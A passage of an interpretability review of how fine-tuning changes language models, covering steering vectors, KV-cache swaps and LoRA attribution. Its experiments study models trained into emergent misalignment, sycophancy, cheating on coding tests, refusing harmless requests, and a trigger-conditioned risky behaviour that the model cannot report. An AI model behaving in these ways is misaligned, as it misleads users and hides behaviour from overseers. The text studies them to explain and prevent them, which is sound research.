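An obvious candidate for such a vector is the activation of "London" minus the activation of "City 12345", which works well in early layers. For functions, however, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the corresponding candidates, and low similarity with each other when training started from different random seeds. Evidently, many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. The success of a trained vector therefore shows that a constant can push the base model into the behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about what the adapter did. The extracted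 vectors perform worse but are better evidence about the adapter.

The extracted vector for cautious choices is also partly readable. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives the highest scores to words for lowering and caution in several languages. Doing the same with the Tokyo vector gives nothing recognisable.

### The adapters could not change attention

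A serious limitation of this study is that it trained adapters only in MLP blocks, so it could not have found a change in the attention matrices. Training that could also alter queries and keys might have solved the same tasks differently. The evidence for near-identical directions is narrower still, because it comes from adapters on a single down-projection, a matrix whose updates algebraically have to push along fixed directions.

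Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the work to larger models and two new tasks. For one task they trained a model to write insecure code, and for the other to play a game in which it must get a user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring". The score is the share of answers in which the model correctly describes its trained behaviour, so it doesn't measure the behaviour itself.

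| | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all matrices in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one down-projection | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The third row only weakly supports Wang and colleagues, because a rank-1 adapter on a down-projection can add only one direction at that layer, whatever it learns. The extracted direction works, which shows only that variation in its size between tokens mattered little, and for insecure code that variation seems to have mattered somewhat. The first row is more informative about the objection. When the attention matrices could change as well, the models described themselves about as accurately on two tasks and somewhat better on the word game. So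 one constant direction is nearly enough to reach the score, at least for simple dispositions. The table doesn't show whether the larger adapters reached it in the same way.

Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the vectors for risky choices and insecure code, this time trained in the same model. The cosine similarities lay between −0.27 and 0.19, and removing one task's direction from the other's vector made almost no difference. Self-description therefore appears to use a separate direction for each disposition rather than a common one.

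### Emergent misalignment, with attention free to change

Most experiments on emergent misalignment put adapters on both attention and MLP matrices, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The standard tool is a mean-difference direction, the model's average activation over misaligned answers minus its average over aligned ones. Such a direction exists for any two sets of answers, so finding one doesn't show that it affects the model's behaviour. Testing that requires adding the direction (steering) or removing it (ablation). *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* did both. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the directions it found converge across fine-tunes and work for both steering and ablation.

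Later experiments show how unequal the two tests are. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and adapters on seven types of projection matrix. He took his directions from the base model, not a fine-tuned one. The base model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Doing this in four subject areas gave four similar sets of directions, and he used the part they shared as a small "persona subspace".

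When Nadaf added a vector from this subspace to the base model at increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers stayed coherent, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. A model fine-tuned on harmful data gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, so adding the vector was enough to exceed the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights.

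Removing the subspace was much less effective. Projecting it out of the fine-tuned model during generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf notes that the rest might travel by other routes, or that the removal might be too weak. The second explanation is plausible because he removed the subspace at three of the model's 48 layers, and the layers in between could write it back.

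Removing the subspace throughout training had a much larger effect, reducing misalignment to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data. This shows that fine-tuning relied on the subspace, but not that broad misalignment has its own direction, separate from the bad advice.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that a model's own misalignment direction was only partly necessary for its misaligned answers. Removing it cut the rate of those answers from 21% to 10%. In the medical model of *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, removing the best single direction closed about a quarter of the gap in safe answers between the fine-tuned and base models. These experiments differ in model size, data and judge, so the exact fractions aren't comparable, but in all three, about half or more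 of the effect remained.

The results of adding a vector vary even more. When Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a direction from one Qwen2.5 model into another that shared only its pretraining, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, against about 1.1% for random directions. This is clear evidence of a causal effect, but the rate is far below 45%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports misalignment from steering vectors alone in Qwen3.5-27B. A moderate strength worked best, and stronger steering mostly produced broken text. A few directions accounted for most of the effect, but no single direction accounted for all of it, and misalignment rose as the vectors kept more of their dimensions.

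A more basic reason for doubt is that little of the total change lies along the misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt measured the average activation shift caused by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With a rank-1 adapter, the shift's cosine similarity with the misalignment direction was 0.17, which is far above chance in a space of several thousand dimensions but accounts for only about 3% of the shift's squared length. With a rank-32 adapter it was 0.11, or about 1%. In the chat versions of the model, more than half of the squared length lay along a different direction, which pointed back towards the model as it was before chat training. This component was just as strong in models fine-tuned on secure code, which were not misaligned. So a fine-tune can produce a large shift that looks like a fixed vector but has little to do with the behaviour under study.

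The direction also depends on the training method. LoRA adapters trained on the insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct misaligned in 3.4% of answers, while full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3% and moved the activations slightly away from the misalignment direction, with a cosine of −0.10. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, did produce broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers. An account of emergent misalignment as one vector therefore has to specify the training method as well as the data, and it might partly describe an effect of LoRA.

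### Which components write the direction?

Researchers can also trace where the misalignment direction comes from when fine-tuning is free to change all the matrices. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each model, they computed a mean-difference direction at layer 23 and ranked the 368 attention heads in earlier layers by how far each moved the base model towards that direction. The same three heads were among the top five in all three models.

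They then let each fine-tuned model write answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those of the base model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With five heads restored | With random heads restored | Share of the shift from the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 22% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 48% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 52% |

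The last column comes from the reverse experiment, in which the base model received the five fine-tuned heads. It gives the resulting shift towards the misalignment direction as a fraction of the full shift between the base and fine-tuned models. The heads accounted for the smallest fraction in the medical model, where restoring them also helped least. With three models and nine test prompts, this is only suggestive, but we would expect it if the heads affect behaviour largely by writing along that direction.

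Replacing the whole output of these heads can't show that fine-tuning changed how they attend, because it also undoes any earlier change that passed through them. In the medical model with adapters only on MLP matrices, the search for a repair also selected attention heads, although their weights had never changed. A fixed direction is compatible with a small set of important heads, since the heads may add that direction to the residual stream.

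### Vectors that improve mathematical reasoning

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested whether fixed vectors can improve reasoning, where the right next step depends on the problem. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates solutions and training rewards the correct ones. They compared training all the weights (full fine-tuning) with training one steering vector per layer, added at every position. These are the results for models trained and tested on the MATH dataset. The last column is the vectors' improvement over the base model as a share of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

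| Model | Base | Full fine-tuning | Vectors only | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the shares ranged from 88% to 100%. Across all combinations of training and test data, the vectors scored between 6.9 points below full fine-tuning and 7.9 points above it. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the base model already has. However, the size of some gains calls for caution, because the reward required a correct answer inside a LaTeX box and two of the base models scored around 1%. Some of the improvement may well come from putting answers in the right format, which a fixed vector could plausibly achieve.

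A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, gives that suspicion some support. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors one layer at a time to study each one separately. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 14.3% before training and 43.8% after full fine-tuning. Training vectors in all layers together raised it to 42.9%, and the best single-layer vectors reached about 40%. A vector at the last layer alone raised it to 29.4%, about half the gain from full fine-tuning.

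Only the conversion into token scores follows the last layer, so a vector added there can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. The last-layer vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. It acts at every position, but boosting "To" has little effect where that word was very unlikely. Appending "To" to the prompt without using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, roughly a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured first word was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped less.

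The vector at the penultimate layer passes through one more layer and works differently. In the Qwen model, more than half of its gain remained when the experimenters inserted it after the attention block, where only the final MLP and the output scores could respond to it. Adding the vector to the value input of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain, while adding it to the input of any single query or key projection changed little. The effect through that head is still constant, because adding the same vector to all of a head's values adds a fixed vector to its output. Consistent with this, a vector trained directly at the point after attention did just as well as the penultimate one. In the Llama model, about 70% of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention, and no single head supplied the rest.

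Sinii and colleagues also tracked the effects of single vectors through the later layers. One layer after a vector was added, the shifts it caused at different tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average. The similarity then fell, though it stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the output. An intervention that is exactly a fixed vector will therefore look much less like one several layers later. Wang and colleagues found near-perfect similarity partly because they measured at the output of the adapted block. Someone who compared two models ten layers after that block could easily conclude, wrongly, that the change was not a fixed vector.

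### Sufficient, necessary or merely similar

For reasoning, the experiments test whether a fixed vector is sufficient. A few thousand numbers per layer, the same for every problem, recover most of the accuracy of the fully trained models, but the experiments don't compare these vectors with the activation shifts in those models. There is more evidence for risk preferences and code names, because the adapters themselves push along one direction and a vector extracted from them reproduces part of the behaviour. But these studies didn't remove that direction from a fine-tuned model to see whether the behaviour would stop. Experiments on emergent misalignment have tested both sufficiency and necessity, and found that a vector was sufficient in some models and only partly necessary.

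Similar directions are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. In Nadaf's comparison, the average shifts of three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. But an average over texts doesn't show whether the shift was the same on each text. Two fine-tuned models can share an average shift even if most of the effect of fine-tuning varies with the prompt.

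A fixed vector can easily be sufficient to produce a behaviour when the base model already has the mechanism for it and the vector only needs to activate that mechanism. This would also explain why orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. The vector is necessary only if fine-tuning doesn't also activate the mechanism in some other way. There is little reason to expect this, because fine-tuning can change hundreds of matrices and training doesn't reward keeping the changes simple.

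## Which fine-tuned behaviours depend on how the prompt was processed?

Researchers can test the KV cache, the stored keys and values through which earlier tokens influence later ones, for sufficiency and necessity, just as they test a vector. The fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient for a fine-tuned behaviour if the base model shows the behaviour when it answers using that cache. It is necessary if the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when it answers using the base model's cache instead. Loos and Eberle ran both tests on 12 tasks in each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B.

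### How the swap works

The base and fine-tuned models differ only in the LoRA adapter, so the keys and values of one fit into the other without any conversion. One model (the source) supplies the cache and the other (the target) writes the answer. Swapping caches between two identical models would change nothing, so any effect must come from the fine-tuning. Loos and Eberle varied how much of the cache the source supplies:

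| Coverage | Keys and values from the source | Left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt minus one | All prompt tokens except the last | The last prompt token and the answer |
| Whole prompt | All prompt tokens | The answer |
| Prompt and answer | All prompt tokens, and each answer token once the target has chosen it | The choice of each next token |

Under "whole prompt", the target still processes the last prompt token to choose the first answer token, and the source's keys and values replace the target's at that position only afterwards. The first answer token therefore has the same probabilities in the two narrower settings, and any difference between them must come from the effect of that one position on later answer tokens.

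In Qwen3.5, 24 of the 32 attention layers don't store separate keys and values for each token. They keep a fixed-size running state that summarises all the tokens so far, so Loos and Eberle copied that state instead.

The tasks fall into three groups. Four are response conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number. Another four are dispositions: emergent misalignment from bad medical, financial or sports advice, and sycophancy, trained on claims about geography and tested on false claims in other fields. The remaining four are capabilities: turning lines of a shipping manifest into JSON records, parsing English commands into trees of labels, and transcribing Georgian or Hungarian words into phonetic symbols. A language model graded the dispositions, and fixed rules scored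 everything else. Each rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers.

### Habits move with the cache, skills mostly don't

Loos and Eberle sort the results by the two tests:

| | Fine-tuned model loses the behaviour over the base model's cache | Fine-tuned model keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned cache is enough for the base model** | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
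| **Fine-tuned cache is not enough** | Misalignment on Qwen under "prompt minus one" | JSON, label trees, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

Most behaviours fall in the top left or bottom right of the table, so the two tests usually agree. The table simplifies some intermediate cases. On Qwen2.5, the fine-tuned cache made the base model write in lowercase only about 48% of the time, and the opposite swap only partly removed the behaviour. Llama's step-by-step reasoning is an exception because the base model already ignores the instruction and reasons aloud at a noticeable rate.

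Misalignment rates are low throughout. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, against 0.0% for the base model. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache, its rate rose to 4.8%, two thirds of the fine-tuned rate. This was with the widest coverage, where the fine-tuned model also supplies the keys and values of the answer tokens, so altered processing of the prompt may account for only part of the 4.8%.

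The capabilities show almost the opposite pattern. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache, it could not produce the JSON records or the label trees, and it only partly managed the transcriptions. The fine-tuned model mostly kept its skills when it used the base model's prompt cache. When the base model also supplied the cache for the answer, JSON extraction and parsing both got worse, and 17 to 41% of the parses degenerated into endless repetitions of a label or a closing bracket. A parser has to keep track of the brackets it has opened, and presumably it does this through keys and values at the answer tokens that the base model computes differently. The skill therefore depends on the fine-tuned weights throughout the answer, including for processing tokens already written.

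Loos and Eberle suggest that a fine-tuned cache activates something the base model can already do. Their choice of tasks may favour this explanation. A suitable prompt could produce any of the four conventions without training. The JSON task, by contrast, uses key names, unit conversions and codes that appear only in the training data, and the parsing task uses 117 intents and 77 slot labels. To transfer these tasks, the cache would have to hold an entire scheme that is new to the base model. It is therefore hard to tell from the experiment whether the cache fails to transfer capabilities in general or only unfamiliar information. The cache itself does not seem to be the obstacle, since Loos and Eberle note that other researchers have matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks by training cache entries directly.

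Arithmetic is another useful case because a chat model can already do some of it. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) trained adapters on Qwen3-1.7B and ran them over the base model's cache, so the adapter processed only the last prompt token and the answer. On 500 held-out word problems from GSM8K, the adapter scored 49.8% this way and 54.4% when it processed the whole prompt. The base model scored 8.4%, which understates its ability because it hit the 160-token limit on every problem. With a second training seed, the adapter lost only 0.8 points. A question-answering adapter lost nothing on 700-token contexts and about 5 to 7 points on contexts of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Both skills remained largely intact, which agrees with the bottom right of the table.

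The evidence on larger models is mixed, and it comes from whole model updates rather than small adapters. *KVShareArena* (2026) tested question answering in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, including six pairs in which one version of a model answered using another version's cache. The loss in quality from the swap varied by model, even between two models of 8 billion parameters. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026), an updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved information more accurately when it used its predecessor's cache, at every length tested. These studies measured skills, so they don't show whether conventions and dispositions depend on which version produced the cache in larger models too.

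### Newly learned facts can take either route

None of the 12 tasks teaches a model facts such as who starred in a film. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) taught invented film casts to four fairly small models: GPT2-XL, Pythia 2.8B and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. It then ran the pretrained model on a test sentence, using the fine-tuned weights only at selected tokens. When those tokens are the first actor's name, this is in effect a cache swap limited to that name, because later tokens attend to fine-tuned keys and values there but use pretrained weights for everything else.

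In some models and sentences, fine-tuned weights at the name alone recovered part of the accuracy, which means the model had attached the co-star to the name as it processed it. In others, fine-tuned weights at the last token before the answer were enough, even though the name carried nothing new. Gemma and Llama relied more on this late lookup than GPT2-XL and Pythia did. Using the fine-tuned weights at both places nearly matched the fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere except those two places brought accuracy close to zero. (An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.)

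Facts therefore don't fit into a single cell of the four-way table. Sometimes either route suffices, and sometimes the model needs both.

### The tokens that carry the shift

A swap of the whole prompt doesn't show which tokens matter. Loos and Eberle therefore extended the source's share of the cache one token at a time, from nothing to the full sequence. To keep the text constant, they used answers that the source model had already written and recorded the target's next-token probabilities along them. With the first $k$ positions patched, the score is

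$$s(k) = \frac{D_{\text{base}}(k)}{D_{\text{base}}(k) + D_{\text{ft}}(k)},$$

where $D_{\text{base}}$ is the average KL divergence of the target's predictions from those of the ordinary base model, and $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the same for the fine-tuned model. A score of 0 means that the target predicts exactly like the base model, and 1 means that it predicts exactly like the fine-tuned one. If the target is at 0.3 nats from the base model and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model, the score is 0.75. It would also be 0.75 at distances of 3 and 1, when the target resembles neither, so the score is only a rough guide to behaviour.

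The score moves in jumps. On Qwen2.5, the base model's predictions moved quickly towards the fine-tuned model's during the default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". This happened for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning, and misalignment from sports and financial advice. The score rose particularly steeply at the word "Qwen", the comma after it, and some of the chat-template tokens. The user's question then added very little. The template tokens between the question and the answer produced another jump, especially at the last token, where it was moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions. This explains the odd entry for misalignment on Qwen in the four-way table, since "prompt minus one" leaves out that last token. Over the answer, the score stayed mostly flat, although it rose for sycophancy.

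Qwen3.5 has no system prompt by default. There, nearly all of the shift for conventions and dispositions happened in the nine template tokens after the question. With everything up to the end of the question patched in, the score was still only 0.02 to 0.17. (Most layers of this model hand over a running state, so it is less clear in this case what it means for one token to carry the behaviour.)

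All these pivotal tokens are the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle take this to suggest that fine-tuning can write a behaviour into positions where the tokens stay the same across examples. This would plausibly be an easy solution for training to find, because a change at a template token helps with every example, whereas a change at the word "invoice" helps only with questions about invoices. System prompt tokens have a further advantage because they come before the question. They can attend only to what precedes them, so their keys and values are the same whatever the user asks, and every answer can draw on whatever fine-tuning changes there.

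A model that learns facts about a film's cast has to tie each fact to the actor's name, because a fact about one actor is useless in a sentence about another. Nief and colleagues found these facts in two places, one of which was the name.

### The piggyback hypothesis

If a behaviour is tied to tokens that every prompt shares, it will also affect questions unrelated to the training data. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice could tie "give harmful advice" to medical words, but it can also tie it to the surrounding template, and then a question about history or money will carry the same signal because it uses the same template.

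In their main experiment, Loos and Eberle replaced a misaligned model's cached keys and values at all positions before the user's question with those of the base model, which restored alignment. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write at length again, so the effect isn't specific to harmful behaviour. They also added a training penalty that keeps the keys and values at template positions close to those of the base model, and this reduced the unwanted spread. The penalty result is the stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because the penalty blocks the proposed route during training, whereas the replacement only shows that the finished model uses it.

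The linear direction for misalignment from the previous section is compatible with this account. The direction could well enter the answer through a constant change at the template tokens.

### When a behaviour stays with its system prompt

A model can also learn a behaviour that appears only under the system prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether a behaviour stays tied to that prompt or also appears under others. For each of four behaviours (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and cheating on coding tests), they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 models in total. A behaviour's narrowness is its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

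Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model from its default state. They averaged the activations at the final input token over 10,000 web texts, with and without the system prompt, and took the cosine distance between the two averages. Behaviours trained under prompts that moved the model further were narrower, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread a behaviour widely, because that prompt leaves the model close to its default. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, in which a default persona influences the model in every context and more specific personas have only local effects.

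An intervention supports this reading. A model was first trained, using ordinary web text, to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When it was then taught to cheat under the mentor prompt, the narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

One experiment tested which tokens the behaviour depends on by replacing the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the base model's. The patch covered either the system prompt and user header or the assistant header, which is the template tokens just before the answer. For the goblin behaviour, models with a narrow habit lost much of it when the system prompt was patched, while patching the assistant header did little. The broadly affected helpful-assistant model showed the opposite. For cheating, the assistant header mattered more in most models. In the helpful-assistant model, patching the assistant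 header at layer 16 reduced cheating from 72% to 46%.

Some of this is expected, because a behaviour that persists when the system prompt changes can't depend entirely on that prompt's tokens, and the assistant header is one of the few things all the prompts share. The patching result is more informative about the narrow behaviours, because the model could have detected the training context at the assistant header and implemented the behaviour there.

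This result may be compatible with the piggyback experiment, in which replacing the cache before the question was enough to undo a broad behaviour, because the two studies define "broad" differently and use different interventions. In emergent misalignment, the behaviour spreads to new topics, often under an unchanged system prompt, while Zhao and colleagues measured how far a behaviour spreads to new system prompts. A cache swap replaces the early tokens' keys and values at every layer, which also changes the information that the assistant header receives from them, whereas a patch at a single layer leaves the fine-tuned keys and values of earlier layers in place. The assistant header might therefore hold a signal that came partly from the system prompt, which would explain both results.

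### Higher learning rates make the cache less necessary

The main experiments of Loos and Eberle used LoRA adapters with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and the result of one of their two tests depends heavily on that rate. They retrained the German model on Qwen2.5 at rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$. At every rate, the base model gave 78 to 97% of its answers in German when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. When the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache instead, its German disappeared only at rates up to $10^{-5}$. It gave 64% of its answers in German at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$. The habit of refusing also survived this swap completely at $10^{-4}$.

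Full fine-tuning follows the same curve at learning rates about eight times lower, so a full fine-tune at $10^{-5}$ still answered in German about 60% of the time. Updating only the matrices that LoRA adapts, without the low-rank restriction, gave nearly the same curve as full fine-tuning, so the difference in learning rate doesn't come from the additional parameters that full fine-tuning can change. Raising LoRA's rank also weakened the reliance on the cache, but only at a higher learning rate.

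For Qwen2.5 and Llama at $10^{-5}$, these are the rates at which the fine-tuned models still showed each behaviour over the base model's prompt cache:

| Behaviour | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | 0–47% | 62–100% |
| Sycophancy | 9–24% | 45–80% |
| Misalignment (5–8% without the swap) | 0% | At most 2% |

With stronger training, the conventions thus move to the top right of the four-way table, where the cache and the fine-tuned weights can each produce the behaviour on their own. After full fine-tuning at $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$, the model itself answered almost entirely in German, but the base model answered in German only 21% of the time when given that model's cache. Where the German habit is located therefore depends as much on the training run as on the habit. The capabilities changed much less. Even at $10^{-4}$, the fine-tuned cache did not enable the base model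 to do JSON extraction or parsing.

### A swap doesn't identify the weights that changed

Any change to the residual stream also changes the keys and values computed from it, even if the attention matrices stay the same. An adapter that modifies only MLP blocks can therefore alter the whole cache from the next layer on, and a swap would transfer its effects too. So a successful swap doesn't show that fine-tuning changed how the model attends. Loos and Eberle put adapters on all the linear matrices, so their results don't show which adapters changed the cache.

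The inference also fails in the other direction, because a change in the attention matrices doesn't have to act through the prompt's cache. Rajput's adapters modified only the query, key, value and output matrices, yet most of the arithmetic skill remained when the base model had processed the prompt.

Queries are not part of the cache, so when the base model answers in German over the fine-tuned model's cache, it computes the queries at the answer tokens with its own matrices. The behaviour therefore doesn't need changed query matrices at those tokens.

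Swapping keys and values separately would help show which matters more. According to Loos and Eberle, *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin et al., 2026) examines the two separately in instruction-tuned models that answer using the cache of the model they were tuned from. Most of the models became more harmful, and the reused values mattered more than the reused keys. At least for safety training, then, the content that attention retrieves from the prompt seems to matter more than how attention is distributed across the prompt.

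It is also unclear which layers of the cache matter, since Loos and Eberle always swapped all of them. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, compared layers in Llama-3.1-8B without any fine-tuning. They gave the model the persona of a terse nurse and inserted a cache from a run with the persona of an anxious programming student. Replacing all layers produced 24.8 of the student's typical expressions per 100 words, replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5, and replacing layers 1 to 8 produced practically none. But the inserted cache came from a separate reply, so it also contained the student's words, and the model may have copied some of them. The study used only one pair of personas and ten samples per condition.

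## Can one behaviour be a fixed vector and still work through attention?

A behaviour can be a fixed vector and still work through attention, since "fixed vector" describes what fine-tuning adds to the residual stream, and attention is one way that addition can affect the answer. A list of the matrices that fine-tuning changed doesn't show whether the addition is a fixed vector or whether it works through attention, because a change in an MLP block can take effect through attention heads, or vice versa.

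### A constant vector that responds to a trigger

In the trigger task of Wang and colleagues, adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt made the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. A fixed vector carries no information about the prompt, so the model must detect the trigger in some other way. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector causes attention to detect it.

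Call the vector $c$. In the next attention layer, it changes the last token's score for each earlier token $j$ by

$$\frac{(W_Q c)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

Suppose the trigger token's value output happens to push the model towards risky answers, but the last token normally attends to it only weakly. Training then only needs to find a $c$ for which $W_Q c$ lines up with the trigger's key. The last token will then attend to the trigger and receive the push towards risk when the trigger is in the prompt, but not otherwise, because no other key matches well.

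In an invented example, a prompt has 20 tokens with equal attention scores, so the trigger gets 5% of the attention. With all the attention, the trigger's value output would raise the risky answer's score, relative to the safe one's, by 4, so in the base model it contributes only 0.2. Here $c$ raises the trigger's attention score by 4, which increases its share of the attention to 74% and its contribution to about 3. On every prompt, $c$ also raises the safe answer's score, relative to the risky one's, by 1. The risky answer then scores about 2 higher than the safe one when the trigger is present, and 1 lower when it is absent.

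Wang and colleagues tested this idea by restoring the base model's queries at the last token, from some layer up to the final one. The trigger stopped working when they restored the queries in all layers. In the example, this would bring the trigger's share of attention back to 5%, and the model would prefer the safe answer by 0.8 even with the trigger present.

This is fairly good evidence for a routing change. Since the vector acts only at the last token, all earlier tokens have the same keys and values as in the base model, and restoring the queries restores nearly the whole attention pattern. If the base model's heads already brought information about the trigger to the last token, and the vector only made the MLP blocks react to it, the behaviour should have survived restoring the queries.

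Wang and colleagues still call the evidence preliminary. They don't identify the heads involved. The explanation requires that the last token attend more to the trigger in particular, and that the trigger's value outputs favour risky answers in the base model, but they don't report whether either is true. Restoring the queries in every layer also undoes rerouting in late layers that may only be a consequence of changes in earlier layers. And the task failed as an example of out-of-context reasoning. On test questions about the trigger itself, both the vector and the LoRA adapters did worse than the original model, so the vector gave the model a conditional behaviour that it couldn't report.

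A cache swap would miss this behaviour, even though the behaviour depends on where the last prompt token attends. The vector leaves the keys and values of every earlier prompt token unchanged, so copying those into the base model would transfer nothing.

### Trained attention matrices, effects in MLP blocks

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, report the opposite mismatch. They trained separate rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B for Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. Although no MLP weights changed, they attribute 58.4% of the measured effect to MLP blocks and 41.6% to attention blocks.

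The percentage comes from intervening on one block at a time. For each input $x$, Zuo and colleagues took the next token $t^*$ that the adapted model considered most likely, ablated the output of block $b$, and recorded how far the probability of that token moved:

$$S_b(x) = \left|\,p_{\text{LoRA}}(t^* \mid x) - p_{\text{ablate}(b)}(t^* \mid x)\,\right|$$

MLP blocks accounted for 57.3% to 59.5% of these scores on all four datasets. But the scores don't separate what fine-tuning added from what a block already did. If the base model needs an MLP block to produce grammatical English, the block will score highly even if the adapter has no effect on it.

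The 58.4% MLP share seems mostly to reflect how much Qwen2.5-0.5B relies on its MLP blocks in general. On three of the datasets, Zuo and colleagues report the share for the model without an adapter, and it is nearly the same, at 56 to 60%. The layers also ranked similarly in the base and adapted models, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.89 across five adapter configurations.

In a separate experiment that measures the adapter's effect more directly, Zuo and colleagues ran the model with the adapter off, saved the output of every block, and then pasted one saved output at a time into a run with the adapter on. Any change in the prediction must then come from the adapter's influence on that block.

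| Training data | MLP share of the adapter's effect | MLP share without an adapter | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 62.4% | 58.1% | 4.3 (2.6 to 6.1) |
| Code | 63.8% | 60.0% | 3.8 (2.4 to 5.2) |
| Dialogue | 62.5% | 56.2% | 6.3 (4.6 to 8.0) |

An independently trained rank-16 adapter gave nearly the same shares. I would not rely much on the last column. Pasting saved outputs into a model without an adapter changes nothing, so the baseline must come from a different intervention.

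By the measure in the first column, well over half of the adapter's effect passes through blocks whose weights never changed. The altered attention matrices change what attention writes into the residual stream, and every later MLP block computes its output from that stream. The reverse case is the bad-medical-advice model whose adapter sat only on MLP matrices but whose repair used 17 attention heads.

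However, these shares can count the same effect more than once. Suppose an adapter changes one attention block, and the change reaches the output only through three MLP blocks in sequence. Undoing the change at any of the four blocks removes the entire effect, so all four get the same score. The MLP share is then 75%, even though the behaviour depends just as completely on the attention block.

Zuo and colleagues also switched off the adapter on one type of attention matrix at a time. The value matrices had the largest share of the effect within attention, about 46%, and the query and key matrices had about 27% each. Together, the query and key matrices, which control routing, account for slightly more than the value matrices, but adding their shares is doubtful because query and key updates interact.

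### Large changes in layers that matter little

With full fine-tuning, the experimenter no longer chooses which matrices can change, but the size of a change is still a poor guide to its effect. Li and colleagues trained every parameter of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-French translation, using two datasets for each task. They found that the layers that changed most were mostly not the ones that mattered most.

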